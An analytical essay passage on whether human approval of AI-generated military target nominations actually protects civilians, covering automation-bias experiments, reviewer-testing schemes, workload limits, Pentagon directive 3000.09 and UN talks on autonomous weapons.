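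The interval is consistent with either a trivial benefit or a large one. The trial also tested the whole package at once, so the traffic light may have produced all of the benefit or only some of it. And because Qazi and colleagues scored diagnostic reasoning across all the cases, we can't tell from a higher average whether the physicians also rejected more good advice. Still, the light takes a reviewer almost no time and, unlike a general warning, varies from case to case.

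In targeting, it is hard to find raters whose errors differ from the software's. Three vision models trained on similar pictures might all mistake pipes under trees for a launcher and show a green light. A model's own confidence score is no better protection in unfamiliar terrain.

Explanations have a worse record. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. An AI that was right 75 per cent of the time gave each participant verdicts on 16 cars. Some participants also saw its reasons in words, and some saw the separate verdicts it reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The last column of the table is calculated from the published results.

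| What participants saw | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice caught | Correct decisions | Wrong advice as a share of advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 32% | 44% | 62% | 22% |
| With separate verdicts | 28% | 36% | 63% | 23% |
| With explanations | 28% | 40% | 64% | 22% |
| With both | 23% | 35% | 67% | 22% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but mainly because people followed the AI more often and the AI was usually right. Averaged over both kinds of display, people followed correct advice 74.6 per cent of the time with explanations, up from 69.9 per cent without them. They caught 37.7 per cent of wrong advice, down from 40.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The separate verdicts measurably reduced the share of wrong advice that people caught, from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent.

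If reviewers in a targeting cell behaved like these participants, they would approve 72 more real targets and 20 more wrong ones per 1,000 nominations with the fullest display than with the plain verdict. By the usual measure this would be a success, but it is an improvement only if approving a wrong target is less than 3.6 times as bad as rejecting a real one. The participants would also have made more correct decisions by accepting every AI verdict, since the AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Such results are common, and Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

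The separate verdicts misled people when they matched. People took agreement between the photographs and the specifications as proof that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, people hardly reacted. In a real system, agreement between independent sensors would be some evidence, so trusting it would be less of a mistake. But targeting software often combines several sources, and a screen on which they all agree could be as misleading as the matching reports that preceded the F/A-18 shootdown.

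Other trials had similar results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong AI suggestions misled both tutors and members of the public, whether the AI gave only a label, wrote out its reasoning or highlighted parts of the text. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which explanations did not fully undo the harm that a biased model did to clinicians' accuracy. According to *Who Does What?*, Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

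The usefulness of an explanation probably depends on whether the reviewer can check it. An analyst can count the wheels if the explanation is "long cylinder on an eight-wheeled chassis", but "contacts consistent with membership of an armed group" gives her a reason to agree without any detail she can check.

### Deliberate friction

If reviewers approve too easily, the software could make approval harder. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which require people to think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by making them wait. The 199 participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with ordinary explanations.

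These designs had two drawbacks. People also followed correct advice less often, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), so some of the gain came from rejecting more advice of any kind, right or wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. The designs helped most with people who enjoy mental effort, and these may not be the operators a commander is worried about. Some studies cited in *Who Does What?* suggest that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse. An analyst who has to answer the same question 200 times a day will probably start clicking through it without thinking.

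Jovchevski and colleagues propose two subtler kinds of friction. A Reflection Machine shows the operator questions, such as why the system made this recommendation and what else could explain the evidence. A defeater is a signal that the output may be unreliable, and the operator has to consult another source to resolve it. For the vehicle under the trees, the question might be what a lorry would look like from this angle, and the defeater might be a warning that the model was trained on few pictures of forests.

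People may also trust the questioner too much. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that its output is questions, not factual claims, which gives people less to defer to. This is only partly convincing, because an analyst can be reassured when no awkward question or defeater appears, much as some staff were apparently reassured when Maven didn't flag stale intelligence.

The paper's case for both tools is philosophical, supported by early work in medicine and public safety, and includes no measured detection rate from targeting. Jovchevski and colleagues also concede that reflection requires some spare time. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide could not have used much of it on a conversation, though its commanders could have held that conversation before the battery went into action.

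### A second reviewer

Adding a second person to supply an independent judgement did not help in Skitka's study, where pairs of students caught no more wrong instructions than students working alone. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects teams. The layered identification procedures on Aegis ships look more promising, but how much they help on their own is unknown.

Mishra and colleagues cite two studies of people advised by several machines. One found that a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI whether it was right or wrong, and the other found that unanimous advisers made people rely on it too much. Human reviewers may affect one another similarly, which is a reason to keep them from seeing each other's decisions.

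Even when reviewers are independent, adding a second one means rejecting more real targets. Suppose that each reviewer catches 60 per cent of wrong nominations and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, and that either can stop an attack. Out of 100 wrong nominations and 900 right ones, a single reviewer lets 40 wrong ones through and rejects 90 right ones. Two reviewers let 16 wrong ones through and reject 171 right ones. The second reviewer thus catches 24 more errors but rejects 81 more real targets, unless somebody re-examines the cases on which the two disagree.

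Using a second reviewer also takes nearly twice the labour. A force could save some of it by sending her only the nominations that the first reviewer had approved, but she would soon realise this and might check them less carefully. Mixing in some that the first reviewer had rejected would stop her from assuming that every nomination had already been approved.

### Planted nominations

Airport security software inserts images of guns and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags and then tells the screener whether she found them. A targeting cell could plant wrong target nominations in the same way. Most importantly, this would measure what share of them reviewers catch. It would also give reviewers feedback and give commanders a fair basis for holding reviewers accountable.

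Suppose a review cell inserts 50 nominations that it knows to be wrong, and its reviewers reject 30. The estimated detection rate and its approximate 95 per cent interval are

$$\frac{30}{50}\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{50}}\approx 0.60\pm 0.14$$

or from about 46 to 74 per cent. That is wide, but it would be enough to refute a claim that the reviewers catch nearly everything. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 370 planted nominations. The interval also assumes that the 50 results are independent. If five analysts each handled ten of them, and some analysts are much better than others, the true uncertainty is larger.

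The cell can use this rate to estimate how many real errors it approved. If its reviewers also rejected 45 genuine nominations that later proved wrong, and they catch 60 per cent of such errors, there were probably about 75 errors in all, of which they approved 30. The ends of the interval give a range of about 16 to 53 approved errors.

These estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, but they may well be easier. The organisers need good evidence that a planted nomination is wrong, so they will tend to pick clear pictures of lorries. Real errors are the ones the software made itself, and a picture too unclear for the software can also mislead a human. Reviewers may also recognise planted items by an old date, a missing intelligence file or a place where the unit isn't operating. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the planted errors but only 30 per cent of the real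 ones, the 45 real errors they found imply that they approved another 105, rather than the 30 estimated from the planted errors.

Planting the software's own past mistakes would help, although a force knows only about those that somebody discovered. It should also plant different kinds of errors, because testing staff with fifty mislabelled lorries would not show whether they would notice that a building in the database had become a school. It should mix in nominations that it knows to be right, because reviewers who suspect a test may reject more nominations.

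Planting wrong nominations could also improve supervision directly by making errors more common. If 50 of 10,000 nominations are wrong, planting another 50 wrong ones roughly halves the strength of evidence a reviewer should want before rejecting one. Each planted nomination would need a hidden marker that stops it before it reaches anyone who can fire, and that marker would need more careful testing than any other part of the scheme.

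The practice at airports shows that organisations can test people continually during routine work, but the rate measured in these tests may not hold for real bombs, which screeners almost never encounter.

### Limits on volume and staffing

All these remedies try to improve the reviewer's judgements, but a force can instead reduce the number she has to make. Kahn and colleagues treat the organisation as a source of automation bias, alongside the user and the technical design, and only the organisation can change her workload.

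Twelve analysts who each spend six hours a day on reviews, at ten minutes per nomination, can review 432 a day. Suppose the software produces 1,000 nominations a day, 5 per cent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Without a limit, 20 wrong nominations a day get through. If the force reviews 432 chosen at random and discards the rest, about nine do. The limit reduces errors even if the extra time doesn't improve anyone's judgement, which makes it more dependable than any of the psychological remedies. It also discards about 540 correct nominations a day, so commanders will want to raise the limit or hire more analysts.

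The extra time is less certain to improve judgement. In the car-price experiment, participants had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, and they still caught only 39 per cent of the AI's errors. The 1993 flight simulation provides better support for relieving analysts of other duties.

Limits are also easiest to abandon when they matter most. A daily cap would have been under great pressure on the first day of the war with Iran. But because buildings don't move, staff could have reviewed the school in Minab at any time in the preceding years, when there was no urgency, and kept the hurried reviews for targets that might move.

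## Human approval as a safeguard in law and policy

Most existing rules call only for human judgement or oversight in general terms. No treaty requires a force to test its analysts with deliberately wrong target nominations or to limit their workload. Governments, more than the rules themselves, present a human's approval as the safeguard.

### What the rules require

The main American rule on weapons that choose their own targets is the U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each attack. A commander who decides where, when and against what kind of target to switch on an autonomous weapon may already have exercised the appropriate level of judgment. American diplomats told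 UN talks in 2018 that the word "appropriate" was meant to be flexible. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the nine-country aircraft experiment, directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office during the 2023 revision. He told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

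Most of the directive's requirements are procedural. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or request more operator input. Defences such as Patriot and Aegis do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, such as incoming missiles, to protect bases or crewed ships.

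The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it leaves out Maven. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that targeting software should count as an autonomous weapon because the decision to strike is increasingly made there. Their proposed definition might not achieve this, because it covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and a force could keep Maven outside it by requiring one click from an operator. Existing definitions share this weakness. They rest mainly on the operator's role, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, and not on how well the operator performs it.

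The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. That deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so the drafters have basic questions to settle.

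The Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report. The new text describes systems in which AI would start an action and a human would monitor it. At present, a human starts the action. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive does not require this, so the Pentagon could drop the promise without violating the directive.

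Congress may make the requirements more specific. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Liang says has lacked a clear definition, but would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how systems selected targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

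America's allies use similar phrases. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is the only one of these texts that deals directly with automation bias. Under the declaration, endorsing states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It isn't legally binding, and it relies on training, which has had mixed results in trials.

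The binding law is older and applies whether a machine or a human proposed the target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide is therefore required to check less than a headquarters that lists a building as a target days in advance.

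Diplomats have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A 2025 draft by the convention's group of governmental experts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggested achieving it by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. The draft concerned weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so it did not cover software that waits for approval. By late 2026 the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

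At the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The conference produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

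Some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to move the talks elsewhere, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did this and obtained treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither treaty.

### The argument for human approval

Officials seldom explain step by step why approval should protect civilians. Their argument seems to need three premises:

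1. A human reviews each attack.
2. That human can recognise the machine's errors.
3. That human refuses when in doubt.

The conclusion is that human approval reduces wrongful attacks to an acceptable level. The premises depend on one another. Let $c$ be the share of wrong nominations that a human reviews, $s$ the share of those that she recognises as wrong, and $w$ the share of recognised errors that she refuses to approve. If she rejects wrong nominations only when she recognises them, the overall detection rate is

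$$d = c \times s \times w$$

With invented values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, $d$ is about 0.43, so more than half of the wrong nominations lead to attacks even though none of the three values looks very low. If the three shares were equal, each would have to be about 97 per cent to catch 90 per cent of errors.

### One decision for many attacks

Some weapons can already attack without waiting for human approval. The Patriot air defense system fires without an order when it is in automatic mode, and some Ukrainian drones finish an attack on their own after losing the link to their operator. Israeli officers reportedly adopted names automatically from a list of suspected militants generated by Lavender, an AI system, after intelligence staff had checked a sample.

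Reviewing each target individually isn't always useful. When a captain on the open sea switches on a system that shoots down missiles flying at the ship, she has judged a class of targets in advance, and approving each shot would add delay but hardly any information. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, argued in *Redefining Human Control* (2018) that human judgement throughout the targeting process can protect civilians better than a narrow focus on the final decision to fire.

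The captain's decision to approve the class in advance is sound because the class contains almost no civilians. It would be dangerous with many friendly aircraft nearby, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. "Men who resemble militants" is a much worse class to approve in advance, because who belongs to it depends on how the software measures resemblance.

### Recognising an error

Critics have their best evidence on the second premise, since operators in many of the experiments missed more than half of the planted errors. Defenders can reply that those operators often lacked the knowledge that makes a human useful. For example, an analyst who has watched a village for months may know that the long vehicle under the trees delivers pipes every Thursday. Anews reports that the UN human rights office doubts machines can make the complex assessments the law requires.

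Knowledge of context gives humans an advantage over software, but only if the person who has that knowledge reviews the target. A reviewer in a distant headquarters may have less information about a village than the software does. At Minab, one analyst's knowledge of the site never reached the main targeting database. A rule requiring human approval does not ensure that the reviewer knows the relevant context.

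Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use reports about the Israeli systems to challenge the assumption that decision-support software merely assists people. They argue that software that identifies, selects and nominates targets can restrict or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences, and that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight.

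The emphasis on precautions is useful because the law requires a force to verify the target, and an officer can approve a strike without verifying anything. Suppose an officer had a minute to spare, enough time to open a recent satellite image, but approved a building as a target without looking. Her approval would not help the force show that it did everything feasible. Software can also make more checks feasible. If a program can compare every building on a target list with recent images overnight, a force that owns the program has less excuse for relying on an old record.

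It can be reasonable for a commander to treat the software's output as part of the verification, since the law requires feasible checks, not perfect ones, and a well-tested program may identify vehicles better than a tired analyst. But the commander then needs evidence that the program is accurate in the place where the force is using it.

### Doubt and restraint

The law seems to support the third premise. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon revised its law of war manual in 2023 and now instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates they are military objectives.

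These rules work only if the reviewer feels doubt, and automation bias can remove it. An officer who trusts the label "missile launcher" has no doubt to resolve in the civilian's favour, and she may treat the label as the information that overcomes the presumption. The rules also set no numerical threshold for how sure she must be. A force could partly fix this by requiring a second source, independent of the software, before anyone treats the presumption as overcome. It would then miss some real targets, especially those that only one sensor can see.

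Defenders also argue that people show restraint that no rule requires. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre recalls a mission in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six walked around his sniper team with some goats, apparently to report the team's position to the Taliban. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her. Scharre believes that the law would have allowed it and that a machine built only to obey the law would have fired.

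Soldiers also kill people whom the law protects, sometimes out of fear or revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines might eventually follow the law better than soldiers do, partly because such emotions would not affect them. His argument is about future weapons, and nobody has shown that current software can judge whether a man with a rifle is trying to surrender.

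The value of human approval depends more on what the reviewer can see than on whether people are generally kinder than machines. Scharre's team could see a child, whereas an officer who receives a man's name, a score and an address has little to make her hesitate. She might hesitate if the screen also showed how many people were likely to be in the house. The Israeli personnel in the replica experiment were warier of the machine's recommendations when many civilians were at risk, so people working from a screen can still show restraint if it gives them the relevant facts.

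### Mistakes that humans make alone

The safeguard argument depends on what counts as "wrongful" and "acceptable". An attack on the wrong person isn't necessarily unlawful, because the legality of a commander's decision depends on the information reasonably available to the commander at the time. A force could therefore obey the law in every attack and still kill many people by mistake, and none of the rules above sets an acceptable number of such deaths.

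One possible standard is how well humans choose targets without targeting software, and they also kill the wrong people. On 29 August 2021, American personnel used drones to follow a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport three days earlier, and the team believed the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the objects the team took for explosives were probably water containers. An American missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

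Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law. The video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer who wasn't looking for a child would easily have missed it. No public account attributes the choice of the car to software. The team had live video and far longer than 20 seconds, but it interpreted what it saw to fit what it already believed.

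Software can instantly compare a target's coordinates with a no-strike list, which might have prevented another mistake. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to Central Command's investigation, the crew sent the building's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing, but staff there did not notice that they matched a hospital on the no-strike list.

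These cases count against simply returning to human-only targeting. But they don't support the safeguard argument, because the people who misread the Toyota are much like the people who would review a machine's nominations. They also don't show which method makes more mistakes. To find out, a force would have to give similar targets to a human team and to a team with software, then count the wrong targets each approved and the real ones each missed. It should also report the total number of attacks.

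### More lawful attacks

The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany raise a separate objection. They point out that nominating targets faster can increase lawful destruction even if every check works.

Suppose that a force finds 20 lawful targets a week and expects each attack to kill two civilians, which its commanders consider proportionate to the military gain. Software then enables it to find 200 equally valuable lawful targets a week. Even if reviewers reject every wrong nomination, attacking all the others raises expected civilian deaths from 40 a week to 400. The proportionality rule requires comparing the civilian harm expected from an attack with the military advantage expected from that attack, so nobody who reviews single nominations has to consider the total.

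The additional attacks might shorten the war and save lives overall. A force with a long list could also choose the targets with the fewest civilians nearby. But someone would have to leave lawful targets alone, and a commander who wants to use all the available aircraft has little reason to do so. The decision belongs to senior commanders and political leaders, who can limit the total number of attacks or the civilian deaths they will accept across a campaign.

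### Oversight as reassurance and as blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He also argued that requiring oversight legitimises flawed algorithms by making them look safe without fixing them. Green was writing about government in general, but his second objection fits targeting well. A vision model that is too unreliable to fire by itself can still enter service as decision support, because a human will approve its output.

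Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. Armed forces could object that a flawed aid with a reviewer may still do better than the people it replaces, and that waiting for proof allows more mistakes like the one in Kabul. That may be true of some systems, but under Green's test the force would have to demonstrate it. Green also wants the evidence open to public scrutiny, which is harder when the system is secret, although an inspector with a security clearance could do part of that work.

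In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise the habit of adding a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses, as though the pair would automatically have the strengths of both. They distinguish several roles the human might play and argue that lawmakers should decide which ones they want. The table applies six of these roles to a targeting officer.

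| Role | What the officer would need |
|---|---|
| Correct errors | Independent information, enough time and the authority to refuse |
| Keep operations going if the software fails | Regular practice without it |
| Give reasons for the decision | Access to the evidence behind the label |
| Respect the dignity of the person targeted | Time to consider him as an individual |
| Take responsibility | Control over what she answers for |
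| Slow the process down | Permission to be slow |

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can't do much to correct errors, but she is still useful because she slows the process to at most 180 approvals an hour. A government should not describe her as protection against errors when her real function is to delay attacks or take formal responsibility for them.

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators who have limited control over an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. They absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects its reputation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death, but the operator of its self-driving test car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame for her inattention,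 but so were the managers who had done little to prevent it.

Military operators have often escaped punishment. Central Command disciplined nobody for the F/A-18 shootdown, and the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. After Kunduz, the military gave 16 people administrative punishments but brought no criminal charges. This weakens the defenders' claim that approval keeps a human answerable, though it differs from the unfairness that Elish describes. It would be unfair to hold an officer responsible for a label she had no means to check, but the commander who gave her only 20 seconds can answer for that decision. A force could make this easier by recording who set the time limit and what evidence of accuracy that person had.

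### Alternatives to approval

Limits on where and how long a weapon operates don't depend on anyone's attention. Suppose a group of autonomous drones mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one and encounters two civilian vehicles per square kilometre each hour. Over ten hours in an area of 100 square kilometres, the drones will encounter 2,000 civilian vehicles and can be expected to attack two. If the commander restricts them to ten square kilometres for one hour, they will encounter 20, and the expected number of wrong attacks falls to 0.02.

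Limiting where and when drones can attack does not necessarily reduce the share of their attacks that hit civilians. If military vehicles have the same distribution as civilian ones, limits that cut the number of civilian vehicles the drones find to a hundredth will cut the number of military vehicles by the same proportion. The share falls only if the commander chooses a place and time with few civilians relative to enemies, such as a trench line instead of a road behind it.

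Limits on the type of target can help where area limits can't, as with the narrower missile criteria that the British inquiry wanted for Patriot. For a fixed building, a limit on the age of the intelligence may be more useful. A rule against attacking a building without recent imagery would have protected the school in Minab better than any limit on the missile's flight. A limit on tempo, such as a daily cap on reviews, reduces errors but also leaves real targets unattacked.

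Unlike human approval, testing before use can reveal how often the software fails. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it errs less than once in 200 nominations, testers need about 600 correct results in a row, under conditions like those of the war in which it will be used. They should also test how often operators catch its errors. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgement, but its policy section sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

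Pentagon AI projects don't always follow existing guidance on testing and monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were in early stages, which may explain part of this. But the Pentagon had filled only three of ten posts in the division that helps staff apply the guidelines, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office for operational testing by two-thirds.

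Records can expose a weakness before the next attack, though they come too late to prevent harm in the attack they document. The Senate draft would require data on how the machine chose its targets. Investigators would also need logs of the reviewer's checks to assess supervision. Collecting reports of near misses, as proposed, could be even more valuable because it would begin to show how often crews stop a machine's mistakes. Crews will report near misses only if they don't expect to be punished for it.

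Suppliers can also impose limits, but these are a weak safeguard against a government determined to remove them. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the company, according to Liang. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must now ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on.

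A ban on autonomous weapons would not depend on human reviewers to catch the machine's mistakes. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, Anews reports. Treating people and objects differently makes sense, because a missile in flight is much easier to identify than a fighter among civilians, and people can surrender. Opponents can point to the military disadvantage. Bondar and Mande argue that indefinite caution isn't neutral, since Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one.

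The proposed bans have the same gap as Directive 3000.09. They would prohibit a drone from choosing and attacking a man on its own because software had classified him as a militant, but they would not prohibit an officer from approving the same attack after 20 seconds, based on the same classification.
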